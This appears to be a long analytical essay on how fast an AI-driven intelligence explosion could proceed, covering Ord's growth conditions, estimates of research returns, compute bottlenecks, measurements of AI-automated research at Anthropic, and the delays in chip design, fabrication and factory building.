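1. The generation times shrink so fast that they have a finite sum. Ord calls this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes divide a journey into infinitely many ever-shorter steps.
2. The improvements add up without limit.

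If the generation times have no finite sum, the loop completes only finitely many turns before any given date, and finitely many finite improvements can't make A infinite. If the improvements add up to a finite limit, A never passes that limit. If the generation times have a finite sum and the improvements don't, the loop completes infinitely many turns within a finite time, and A passes every finite level in that time.

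Meeting one condition by a wide margin can't make up for failing the other, as Ord shows with two imaginary loops. In the first, the turns take 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ of a month and so on, and each turn multiplies A by 2^A. This loop never reaches infinity, because its generation times shrink slightly too slowly. In the second, the *n*th turn takes 1/n^1.01 months, barely less than in the first, and adds only 1/n to A, but the loop reaches infinity after about 100 months.

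Ord concludes that generation time drives the whole effect. This is mathematically right, but the example also shows that we can infer little about any particular year from the fact that a process eventually reaches infinity. If A starts at 1, the first loop raises it to a 620-digit number in about two months. A month before the second loop reaches infinity, it has added only about 460 to A, so anyone living through both would surely call the first one the explosion.

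Shrinking doubling times do not mean that growth will become infinite either. In the monthly series above, the doubling time shrinks towards zero even though each turn still takes a month. Ord's example is a measure that grows by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after. Its growth is accelerating, but a curve that never becomes infinite fits it well. No measurement over a limited period can establish whether growth will become infinite.

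Li and colleagues reach a similar result with a different model, in which the AI systems doing the research are always a fixed number of months behind the latest software. With any such delay, however short, A never becomes infinite, whatever the value of r. But growth can still be very fast. With a delay of three months and r at about 1.39, the total number of doublings itself doubles about every 6.4 months in the long run. Software that had improved a thousandfold (10 doublings) would reach a millionfold improvement (20 doublings) 6.4 months later, and a trillionfold improvement (40 doublings) 6.4 months after that.

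### A floor of three months

Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to get close to zero, because each kind of improvement probably needs some minimum time. Suppose the first doubling of speed in the simple form of Solomonoff's series takes two years, and no doubling can take less than three months. The first four doublings take 2 years, 1 year, 6 months and 3 months. After these 3.75 years, machines are 16 times as fast as at the start. Every later doubling also takes three months, so speed then grows 16-fold each year.

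| Years from the start | No floor | Three-month floor | Doubling every two years throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.75 | 16 times | 16 times | 3.7 times |
| 4 | infinite | 32 times | 4 times |
| 5 | – | 512 times | 5.7 times |
| 10 | – | 537 million times | 32 times |

The floor prevents infinite growth, but growth is still extremely fast. In the tenth year alone, machines with the floor speed up by the same factor as they would in eight years of ordinary progress. Ord points out that even if AI only made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, each year would bring a decade of progress. He thinks that alone could be dangerous.

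The minimum doubling time matters far more than the first few steps. If it is one year, speed would only double annually after the second year, whereas if it is one month, speed would eventually grow about 4,000-fold a year.

If there is a floor, Ord considers it plausible that an intelligence explosion would go through four phases:

1. People do the research, and AI improves exponentially at a human pace.
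2. AI takes over more of the work and generation times fall, so growth is faster than exponential.
3. Generation times reach their minimum. Growth is exponential again, at a much higher rate.
4. AI approaches some limit and levels off.

In the last phase, progress might stop far short of the greatest intelligence that physics allows, because silicon chips or neural networks have reached their limits or because there is too little data on some subjects.

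The third phase depends on Ord's assumption that every turn improves AI by the same percentage, as in Solomonoff's series. If each turn added only a fixed amount, growth would become linear. In Li and colleagues' model, later turns bring larger percentage gains because more and better AI researchers work on them, so growth keeps accelerating even though the delay never gets shorter. A minimum generation time therefore rules out infinite growth, but it rules out further acceleration only if the gains per turn also stop growing.

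There are also several loops, of very different lengths. In seconds, an AI agent can redesign its scaffolding, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. Better methods of training a new model take months to develop and use. A successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique that prints the finest patterns on today's chips, might take decades. Ord expects the shortest loops to run out of improvements quickly, because each changes only a small part of what makes an AI good at research. Rewriting the scaffolding, for example, doesn't change the underlying model.

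Much therefore depends on how far progress can go between turns of the slower loops. If rewriting software around an existing model could improve it a thousandfold, the length of a training run would hardly matter at first. If it yields only a few doublings, further progress has to wait for the next training run. Forethought argues that the training loop could get shorter, since more efficient algorithms reach the same ability with less computation. Ord accepts this but expects the loop to reach a minimum length, which would end the acceleration early.

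## How fast can AI research run once AI does it?

AI research runs closer to machine speed than any other experimental science. Its experiments run on computers, and its product is a file that a company can copy to every machine it owns, so researchers never wait for cells to grow or parts to arrive. But they still wait for chips, because testing an idea usually means training a model.

AI could already do the thinking in research faster than people. In one set of tests of AI research skills, models wrote an average of 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, count that many tokens as one researcher's working day. Writing them takes about two hours at 68 tokens a second, the standard speed of Claude Fable 5, and eleven minutes at 750, the speed of GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras wafers. At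 those speeds, the models would think very roughly 4 to 43 times as fast as a person.

Chan and colleagues use the same figure to estimate the size of the workforce. OpenAI has enough chips to generate about 10¹³ tokens a day, which they convert into 20 million researchers, though the number could be ten times higher or lower. They assume that expert-level AI will cost no more to run than present models. OpenAI would also have to stop serving its customers to free all its chips for research.

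### One cycle, from idea to finished model

A cycle of research starts with an idea and the code to test it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the work of building a leading model into research and engineering, which includes writing code and overseeing the training. AI has taken over the engineering first. Chan and colleagues report that AI wrote a few per cent of Anthropic's approved code in January 2025 and over 80 per cent in May 2026. Choosing what to try is harder to automate. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison at Anthropic in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for Claude models released in 2025.

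Even a very small experiment can last longer than the thinking that precedes it. In one example task from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a test of how well AI systems choose experiments, the researcher picks 500 million tokens of training text from a pool of 5 billion and trains a model with 33.5 million parameters on them. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, one run takes about 10¹⁷ operations, or 17 minutes on an H100 working at a tenth of its peak speed. In that time a model writing 750 tokens a second would produce 750,000 tokens, a day and a half's work by Chan's measure.

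If an idea works on a small model, researchers test it on a larger one, because it may not work at large scale. Experiments took 90 per cent of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024, and final training runs took only 10 per cent, according to an Epoch AI estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues. A researcher with a promising idea may have to wait for chips before the experiment starts.

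The longest step is the training run itself, which can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues.

Finally, the company has to find out what the new model can do. Automatic tests such as Humanity's Last Exam take hours or days, but models can become too capable for existing tests to measure. Anthropic reports that METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, could credit Mythos Preview only with tasks of "at least" 16 hours, because measuring anything longer would need new tasks. People need time to write those. Jaffe and Sherburn spent about 30 hours writing each of their tasks, before any human expert had attempted it. A company could skip some of this testing to save time, so the length of this last step is partly a matter of choice.

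### Ways round the three-month run

A company can make an existing model much better through post-training, the further training that follows the main run, without training a new model from scratch. Epoch AI found in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score on its Capabilities Index, a single measure of general ability, began to grow almost twice as fast in April 2024. Around that time, developers turned to reasoning models and put more effort into reinforcement learning, a form of post-training in which a model learns from the success or failure of its own attempts.

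More efficient methods also shorten the main run. Chan and colleagues mention both ways around the delay but consider it unclear how much either can help.

Faster progress would also make long runs less attractive. Suppose a company with a fixed stock of chips wants the best possible model by a certain date. A longer run does more computation, but it has to start earlier, with less efficient methods. If efficiency doubles every T months and the company can't change its methods halfway through, the best length is

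T ÷ ln 2 ≈ 1.44 × T

Chan and colleagues use a doubling time of 4.5 months for training efficiency, which makes the best length for a training run about six and a half months. If software improved ten times as fast, the best length would be about 20 days. A 20-day run does less than a quarter of the computation of a three-month run, but a month of progress at that pace would make up the difference. Training runs take months partly because methods improve slowly enough to make long runs worthwhile, so three-month runs don't set a three-month floor on generation time, the length of one turn of the self-improvement loop.

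### How much of the work AI does now

Anthropic published the most detailed measure of automation in September 2026. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes the method. Anthropic divided its work on developing models into 378 categories, weighted each by the staff time it takes, and rated how far AI had automated it. On this measure, Claude led about 1 per cent of the work in early 2026 and 26 per cent in August, with people supervising only at a high level. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings and published only the totals, so outsiders can't check which tasks make up the 26 per cent.

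If that quarter of the work took no time and nothing else changed, the whole would be only 1.35 times as fast, by Amdahl's law. The effect could be larger, because AI also helps with the rest of the work, or smaller, because staff time is only one input to research.

METR tried to measure the effect on progress itself in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent eleven weeks studying internal data on models, chips and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, and including other companies'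 models gave 1.4 times. The team saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

This is the best evidence so far that AI is speeding up AI research, but outsiders can't examine much of it. METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative. A doubling in the pace of progress also doesn't prove that AI caused it. Epoch AI found a similar jump in 2024, when AI did very little research, and new training methods are the more likely explanation for that jump.

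People also disagree about how much faster researchers must work to double the pace of progress. In spring 2026 Anthropic's staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, which Cunningham and colleagues think is probably too high. Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take an improvement roughly ten times larger than this, or about fortyfold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a much lower guess, that progress would double if researchers worked about five times as fast.

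By Amdahl's law, the fortyfold figure implies that labour makes up 51 per cent of the work, and the fivefold figure implies 63 per cent. When waiting takes up nearly half the time, a small change in its estimated share greatly changes the speed required. METR's later estimate of a doubling fits Redwood's figure better, unless Anthropic's researchers had become many times more productive since the spring.

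AI still fails at parts of AI research. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 cannot solve some debugging problems from OpenAI's research that experienced people solve in hours or days.

### Would progress keep accelerating?

After full automation, progress accelerates only if r, the returns to research effort, exceeds 1. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill estimated r from past growth in three branches of AI and got central values between 1.2 and 1.9. Tadepalli lists their results for two of the branches beside an earlier estimate for chess programs, and Chan and colleagues give the range for the third.

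| Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Reinforcement learning | between 1.2 and 1.9 | 0.38 to 2.71 |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |

Only the range for language models lies entirely above 1. The data are also weak. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the people who had published papers in a field, which misses contributions from neighbouring fields. The number of chips multiplied over the same period, and some improvements, such as the transformer design behind today's language models, give much larger gains when there is more computing power. Chan and colleagues point out that an estimate crediting such gains to researchers alone will be too high for a world in which the number of chips stays fixed.

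Other errors make the estimates too low. Most estimates leave out the gains from post-training and from better software tools around the model. They also treat a more capable model only as a larger number of researchers, although one brilliant researcher may achieve more than any number of mediocre ones.

In September 2026 Chan and colleagues worked out what Ho and Whitfill's estimates would mean for speed. They averaged the estimates for the three fields, which gave a λ (how much extra researchers help) of 1.40 and a β (how quickly ideas get harder to find) of 1.01, so r is about 1.39. Each doubling of software quality then takes 76 per cent as long as the one before, and about 8.5 doublings make progress ten times as fast. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months and rounding up to nine doublings, the total is

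4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

After about a year and a half, a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take five weeks.

The value of λ in this calculation is surprisingly high. At that value, doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas Tadepalli and Ord both assume that λ can't exceed 1. With r still at 1.39, the same method gives 23 months if λ is 1 and 44 months if λ is 0.5. We therefore can't tell how fast an explosion would be from estimates of r alone.

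However, the calculation starts at today's pace, which is mostly the work of human researchers. Millions of AI researchers might raise the pace as soon as they started work. The calculation also assumes that nothing else slows progress, but Chan and colleagues list several things that could, including the length of training runs, a shortage of training data and the limited supply of chips for experiments.

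### Can more researchers make up for too few chips?

If AI supplied unlimited research labour, the stock of chips for experiments would stay the same at first. The extra labour might compensate by designing better experiments, or it might only add to a queue of untested ideas. Economists measure how readily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If σ is above 1, enough labour can make up for any shortage of chips, but if it is below 1, the supply of chips limits the pace of research however much labour is added.

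In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over those years, computing power became far cheaper relative to wages. The more easily a company can replace staff with chips, the more chips per employee it should buy in response. Whitfill and Wu analysed 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, in two ways.

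The first version uses the total computing power for research as an input. It gives a σ of 2.58, so labour and chips replace each other easily. The second instead uses the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. Those models have grown so fast that each such experiment has become more expensive, even though computation has become cheaper. The estimate of σ is then −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

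The opposite answers come from the same data, and the data don't show which is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Under that assumption, the second version fixes research compute when it fixes training compute, so it can detect substitution only through changes in the number of staff. Whitfill and Wu warn that this result in particular could be badly wrong if the ratio changed over time. The ratio is also highly uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that experiments used nine times as much compute as final training runs, rather than a third, although the two estimates may define research differently.

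More efficient software lets the same chips run more experiments if researchers keep testing ideas on models of the same ability. But if every gain in efficiency goes into more capable models, and experiments have to keep up with them, the number of possible experiments doesn't rise. Much depends on whether small experiments can predict what will happen in large models. AI developers already make some predictions of this kind from very small models, and Chan and colleagues think more research could improve them.

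A ceiling also need not be low. Tom Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* works through a standard formula in which unlimited AI labour makes software progress about 30 times as fast while the chips stay the same. If labour and experiments start out equally important, the formula gives a maximum speedup of 2^(σ/(1−σ)), assuming that progress is proportional to research effort:

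| σ | Maximum speedup from unlimited labour |
|---|---|
| 0.83 (Davidson's example) | 32 times |
| 0.67 | 4 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0 | none |

A year's progress takes about 11 days at the top of the table and six months at a σ of 0.5. Chips are a bottleneck at all these values of σ, so knowing that σ is below 1 isn't enough to determine how fast AI research could go.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest better ways to find out how much research progress depends on labour and computing power. A company could give teams randomly chosen amounts of each and compare their progress. This would be expensive with human teams but cheaper with AI agents. The cheapest method would be to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the chips or both.

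### Getting more from each experiment

TasteVal measures how much a researcher learns from a given amount of computing power. Jaffe and Sherburn set eight problems in AI research, such as choosing training data or improving an existing model. The AI system under test proposes experiments in words and interprets the results, while a second AI system, the same in every run, writes the code. Each run has 40 hours of computing time on one H100 chip and must finish within five days. The tested system can write any number of tokens in that time.

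For comparison, Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two experts attempted each problem with the same equipment. On average, the best human attempt at each problem needed 2.3 times as much computing time as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same score. The 95 per cent interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, because there were only eight problems.

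This matters to the dispute about chips. If experiments are the bottleneck, adding researchers of the same ability helps little, but a researcher who chooses experiments twice as well gets as much from one chip as others get from two. Because the runs used one chip and one experiment at a time, choosing better experiments also saves time. Opus 5.5 would need about 17 hours for an experimental programme that took the best expert 40.

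The efficiency with which the best models use experiments has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. The quality of their final results, regardless of how much computing time they took, has not accelerated in the same way and has doubled about every 14.6 months throughout.

They also have weaknesses that the average doesn't show. The best human experts first measured how much results varied by chance and then ignored any improvement smaller than that, but Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a gain was real. Jaffe and Sherburn also hid the scoring method on four of the problems, which is closer to real research. The efficiency of two Claude models then fell by roughly half, though with so few problems the drop could be due to chance.

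None of the 540 classified AI solutions contained a truly new idea, and neither did any of the human solutions. Most of the AI solutions combined or adjusted known methods. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for invention, in which case the test can't measure whether AI is capable of it.

TasteVal also offers some evidence on whether extra thinking can reduce the number of experiments needed. In one variant, Claude Opus 5.0 had to keep thinking while an experiment ran, until it had written 200,000 tokens or the experiment had finished. It used computing time 1.38 times as efficiently but cost 53 per cent more. The interval for the efficiency gain runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the gain may not be real. If it is, faster chips would help, because a model could do more thinking during the same wait. Writing 200,000 tokens takes 49 minutes at 68 tokens a second and less than five minutes at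 750.

A researcher who could predict the result of an experiment wouldn't need to run it. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions and the results of earlier ones. The best models' accuracy is about halfway between what you'd get by repeating the last score and the limit set by random variation. If the present trend continues, models would close 90 per cent of that gap around October 2030.

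All eight problems give quick, clear feedback and need only one chip, while companies test ideas on thousands of chips at once. If the gain carries over to that scale, it would ease the bottleneck considerably. Otherwise, Whitfill and Wu's second version remains a serious possibility.

### Is the loop strong enough to sustain itself?

Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI progress would keep accelerating without any more human researchers or chips. They measure AI's ability in points on Epoch AI's index, on which Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7. They assume that each doubling of research effort about doubles software efficiency, because both have roughly tripled each year in recent years. Doubling efficiency, they estimate, adds about 4.5 points to the index. For the feedback loop between AI ability and research to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must in turn double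 research effort, so each point must increase it by about 15 per cent.

The actual figure appears to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. If AI made Anthropic's researchers four times as productive over that period, each point raised their productivity by about 9 per cent. Productivity would have had to rise about ninefold to reach the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop was not yet strong enough, though they expect the gain per point to be rising. Progress can still speed up below the threshold, as METR found at Anthropic, so long as companies keep adding chips and people.

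Their calculation leaves out the skill that TasteVal measures. In Jaffe and Sherburn's data, the best models' efficiency with experiments has recently doubled every 4.6 points, or grown about 15 per cent a point. If research consisted only of experiments, this improvement alone would bring the loop almost exactly to the threshold. Jaffe and Sherburn calculate that if AI ran every experiment and no money went to human researchers, the loop would sustain itself across most of the range of assumptions that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible. If a third of the money still went to people, the loop would sustain itself only in the upper half of that range, and nowhere in the range once experiments took more than about 30 per cent of spending. These results assume that experimental skill improves as fast in real laboratories as on eight small problems.

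Tadepalli's model, published in October 2026, separates two kinds of progress that r combines. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work a chip does on those tasks. If only efficiency improved, the tasks left to people would soon limit the speed of research, as in Amdahl's law. If AI learned to do nearly everything but became no more efficient, the same chips would have to cover more tasks, and the number of AI researchers would never grow. A lasting acceleration requires both to improve fast enough.

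Tadepalli estimates capability from METR's measurements of the longest tasks that AI can complete about half the time, with length defined as the time a skilled person needs. Since 2023 that length has doubled every 131 days. Tadepalli infers from the spread of task lengths in METR's tests that each doubling lets AI take over about 60 per cent of the work that only people could do before. Software accounts for a little under half of the trend, and more computing power accounts for the rest. Efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year, and the staff of leading laboratories about 2.4-fold.

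Each kind of progress has its own version of r, and both must exceed 1 for an explosion to occur. The central estimate is 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, so efficiency is the likelier obstacle. When Tadepalli drew 200,000 sets of values from the uncertain ranges, both figures exceeded 1 in 49 per cent of them. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion. Nearly half of the uncertainty comes from the rate at which efficiency improves, for which published estimates differ tenfold. The model also includes only the chips that run AI researchers. It leaves out the chips needed for experiments and training, so the draws that end in an explosion assume that those never run short.

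## How long does it take to make better chips?

Models of a software-driven explosion hold the number of chips fixed. AI researchers who ran short of chips for experiments would presumably try to design better ones and get more of them made. Chan and colleagues note that a company can put better AI software to work on research almost immediately, whereas better hardware usually depends on manufacturing and construction cycles that last years. Faster thinking could shorten only the parts of those cycles that people spend thinking.

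### From design to data centre

A chip design begins as code that describes what the circuits should do. In Siemens' *2026 Functional Verification Study*, a survey of 604 people who work on chip projects, checking the design took roughly half of project time. Engineers alternate between simulating the design on existing computers and working out what caused the faults they find.

Most designs still contain faults when they reach the factory. Only 5 per cent of the custom chip designers Siemens surveyed said their first version in silicon was fit for production, down from 14.4 per cent in 2024. The others had to correct the design and manufacture it again, usually more than once.

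The manufacturer needs a set of masks, plates that carry the pattern for each layer of the chip. Making them usually takes a few weeks. The factory then builds up the chip on a wafer, one layer at a time. For each layer, it deposits material, coats the wafer with a light-sensitive film, projects the pattern onto the film, etches away the unwanted material and inspects the result. The whole process can take 1,400 steps, according to Yinug's *Chipmakers Are Ramping Up Production to Address Semiconductor Shortage*, a 2021 article for the American chip industry's trade association. Yinug puts the average time in the factory at 12 weeks, and at 14 to 20 for advanced chips.

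Wafers spend most of those weeks standing in line. An engineer writing on EmbeddedRelated collected estimates of one to two days per layer and explained that most of this is waiting for a free machine. The machines are so expensive that factories keep them as busy as they can. In the simplest model of a queue, with jobs arriving at random, the average time a job spends at a machine, including the wait, is

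working time ÷ (1 − u)

where u is the share of the time that the machine is busy. At 80 per cent, a job takes five times as long as the work itself. At 95 per cent it takes twenty times as long, so the factory makes 19 per cent more wafers but each takes four times as long. Real factories schedule their wafers and do better than this, but they face the same trade-off. Yinug reports that they typically run above 80 per cent when demand is high, and some at 90 to 100 per cent.

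The 12 weeks are therefore partly a commercial choice. A factory could finish each wafer much sooner by making fewer of them, as EmbeddedRelated points out. If wafers spend more than half that time waiting, the physical work takes less than six weeks.

Next, another plant cuts up the wafer, packages the chips and tests them. ECIA, a trade association for electronic components, estimates that this takes four to eight weeks. Customers can wait longer than these stages take in total, because an order may sit in a queue before the factory starts on it. Installation is quick if the building is ready. Nvidia said that when xAI built a large data centre in Memphis in 2024, training began 19 days after the first rack arrived.

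| Stage | Usual time | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|
| Design and verification | one to three years, about half of it verification (share from Siemens) | thinking and simulation |
| Masks | a few weeks | physical process |
| Passage through the factory | 12 weeks on average, 14 to 20 for advanced chips (Yinug) | physical process and queues |
| Packaging and testing | 4 to 8 weeks (ECIA) | physical process and queues |
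| Installation | weeks, in a finished building | physical work |

### What faster design would save

Suppose a company spends two years on design and verification, then waits 17 weeks for its first wafers. It finds a fault, waits another 17 weeks for corrected wafers and spends 6 weeks on packaging. Not counting the time to make masks, the project takes 144 weeks. If thinking and simulation took no time, it would take 40 weeks, which is 3.6 times as fast. If the AI also got the design right the first time, which depends on how well it designs rather than how fast it thinks, the project would take 23 weeks, which is 6.3 times as fast.

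Some corrections take less time than a full pass. Fixing a fault in the upper layers of wiring may require new masks only for those layers, and a manufacturer that has kept some half-finished wafers can start from those. One chipmaker, Pericom, could finish such wafers in as little as five weeks, according to EmbeddedRelated.

AI already does some of this design work. In 2021 Google researchers reported that a program could arrange the main blocks of a chip in under six hours, a job that had taken engineers months, though other specialists disputed the comparison. By 2026, AI was common in verification. Siemens' *AI in Functional Verification* (2026) reports that 82.8 per cent of participants used it beyond trials, mostly to find the causes of faults, write tests and analyse what the tests had covered. Only 9 per cent had integrated it broadly across the process. The obstacles participants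 mentioned most were fitting AI into existing tools, data quality and trust in the results.

Participants most often reported higher productivity and faster debugging as benefits of AI. Those benefits are hard to see in whole projects, since most were behind schedule and first versions failed more often than two years earlier. AI may still be helping, because designs have also become more complicated and the results might have been worse without it, but there is no good evidence yet that it has greatly shortened the time from idea to finished chip. The survey counted older machine-learning methods as AI, so the 82.8 per cent doesn't measure how many teams use anything like the agents that rewrote Bun.

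### New factories and new methods

An existing factory can make a new chip design, but a large increase in output requires new factories. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, began building its first large factory in Arizona in April 2021 and started mass production there at the end of 2024. Its factory in Kumamoto, Japan, took about a year less, from April 2022 to December 2024. TSMC blamed a shortage of skilled workers for delays in Arizona, so at least part of the difference was not due to physical limits.

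A newly built factory doesn't produce enough working chips at first. Yinug estimates that perfecting the manufacturing process takes about 24 weeks. Most of this work is trial and error on real wafers, and each trial that needs a finished wafer takes months. Better simulation might reduce the number of trials.

A chipmaker can more easily use money to build several factories at once than to finish one sooner. TSMC aims to start mass production of N2, its 2-nanometre generation of chips, at five facilities within a year, which Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap* calls unprecedented. This should greatly increase the supply of these chips, but it doesn't mean that any of the five facilities was built faster.

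New manufacturing methods take the longest. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography took more than thirty years to get from the laboratory to mass production. Hiroo Kinoshita, at the Japanese telephone company NTT, projected the first patterns with EUV light in the mid-1980s. The Dutch company ASML delivered prototype machines to research centres in 2006. Samsung and TSMC began mass production with later models in 2018 and 2019.

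The light was very hard to work with. Air and glass absorb it, so the machine has to operate in a vacuum and focus the light with mirrors. It makes the light by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin 50,000 times a second. For years the light was too dim. A dim source can still print a good pattern, but it prints too few wafers an hour to pay for the machine. ASML did not reach the 250 watts its customers wanted until 2017.

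A project like this could take less than thirty years. For much of that period, chipmakers could get finer patterns out of older machines, so they had little reason to hurry. In 2012, Intel, TSMC and Samsung invested in ASML to speed up the work. But researchers also had to build each new light source and mirror to find out whether it worked. ASML went through at least four generations of machine between 2006 and 2017. If each had needed a year of building and testing, and the thinking in between had taken no time, the work would have taken about four years instead of eleven.

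### Three loops with different delays

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three feedback loops by what the AI improves. In the software loop, AI writes better algorithms and produces better training data. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research of companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, so the same factories can make better chips. In the chip production loop, AI and robots make more chips by mining and transporting materials and by building and running more factories.

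| Loop | Main delay | Chance that it accelerates by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Software | about 3 months to train a new model | about 50% |
| Chip technology | months to bring new technology into factories, then many months to print the chips | about 65% |
| Chip production | years to build factories | about 80% |

The percentages, which Davidson and colleagues call very rough, leave out obstacles such as regulation and war. The slowest loop is the most likely to accelerate, because twice as many robots can build about twice as many factories, but improvements may not increase in proportion to the number of researchers. Davidson and colleagues expect AI to automate the loops in the order of the table. Software research needs no physical work, and AI companies have all the data on how they do it, while much of the knowledge behind chip research is held in other companies, where it passes from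 master to apprentice.

A factory can start making a new chip design within weeks, but the design adds little to total computing power until the new chips are a large share of those in use. Davidson and colleagues estimate from the growth of Nvidia's revenue that factories take about 12 months to make as many AI chips as already exist. If each new chip is twice as good as an old one, the world's AI computing power would triple in that year, instead of doubling as it would with the old design. The new design would therefore add only 50 per cent, whereas software that was twice as efficient would double the output of every chip as soon as it was installed. A company could shorten the wait for its own largest training runs by giving them a bigger share of the new chips.

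Davidson and colleagues don't expect the slowest step in a loop to limit its speed permanently. AI would take over the quick steps first, and the resulting better AI could then shorten the slow ones, for example by finding faster ways to build factories. This is plausible, since queues, a lack of skilled builders and years of low investment account for much of the time. But a faster building method yields no chips until a factory has been built with it, so the first turn of the loop gains much less than later ones.

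### What Moore's law cost

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues, found that each doubling now takes 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. This is a common example of diminishing returns, because the extra researchers only kept progress at the same pace.

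The same figures look much better for an intelligence explosion. As 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* points out, chips improved about a millionfold between 1971 and 2011, while investment grew 18 times. A millionfold is 20 doublings, and 18 times is a little over four, so each doubling of research effort came with

20 ÷ 4.17 ≈ 4.8 doublings

of chip performance. (80,000 Hours gives a fivefold improvement for each doubling of investment, but at that rate chips would have improved only about 800 times.) By the usual method, r for chips is therefore nearly 5, compared with a central estimate of 1.89 for language models.

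Suppose that AI does all chip research, that every doubling of chip performance immediately doubles the number of AI researchers, and that λ is 1. Each doubling then takes 58 per cent as long as the one before. If the first takes 24 months, the next four take 14, 8, 4.6 and 2.7 months.

Today's factories could not keep up with this pace for long. An advanced wafer needs at least 14 weeks in the factory and about 6 more for packaging. The total, 4.6 months, is as long as the entire fourth doubling. The fifth doubling would end before a wafer started on its first day had left the factory. From then on, progress would depend on how fast factories could work, no matter how many ideas the AI researchers had. If each round of improvement takes several months, the loop cannot meet the condition Ord derived for infinite growth.

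The estimate of r is also too high for this purpose, because some of the gains it attributes to researchers came from better laboratories and equipment. Davidson and colleagues expect r to be lower when thinking is the only input counted. It should fall further as chips approach physical limits. Davidson and colleagues think chip technology could improve about a hundredfold within the present approach, and about a millionfold if it came close to the theoretical minimum of energy per operation. Since 2005 most of the improvement has been in throughput, so future doublings may add many more AI researchers without making each one think much faster.

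Hardware and software can make up for each other's weaknesses. Better software gets more research out of each chip, including research on chips, and better chips run more AI workers and train better models. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues summarise what their economic model implies about how much automation these feedback loops need.

In the model, growth becomes explosive once AI does 13 per cent of the tasks in every part of the economy. This threshold is surprisingly low because the model assumes that tasks only people can do never become bottlenecks. Returns to chip research have been so high that automating a task there brings the threshold closer by about ten times as much as automating one in the production of final goods, according to this summary, though the working paper puts it at five times. In an economy just past the threshold,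 growth may still take decades to become very fast. The summary mentions physical constraints on building computers among the things that will decide how fast the process goes.

### Why money did not end the memory shortage

In 2026, the companies building AI data centres need far more memory chips than the industry can supply, and they have plenty of money. If money could remove the delays in chipmaking, the shortage should have ended quickly.

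The time it takes to process a wafer can't explain much of a long chip shortage. A factory with spare machines could turn extra orders into finished chips in about half a year, so a shortage that lasts longer means there aren't enough machines, or enough factories to put them in.

Manufacturers had good reason not to build more factories earlier. During the chip shortage of 2021, companies added capacity, and then demand fell. EmbeddedRelated describes a glut of memory by the end of 2022, while buyers of chips for cars and industrial equipment were still waiting. Memory makers cut their investment sharply in 2023. A factory started during a shortage produces its first chips about three years later, perhaps during the next glut. Makers of older kinds of chips are even more reluctant to build, because a new factory has to compete with old ones whose machines are already paid off. They tend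 to wait for a customer to share the cost or guarantee orders.

Memory prices began to climb steeply in late 2025. A factory started at the end of that year and built as fast as TSMC's in Japan and Arizona would reach mass production between mid-2028 and mid-2029. Companies that were already constructing buildings can install machines in them sooner. Memory makers had been cautious about expanding, so they lacked the capacity when buyers wanted it, and building it now takes time.

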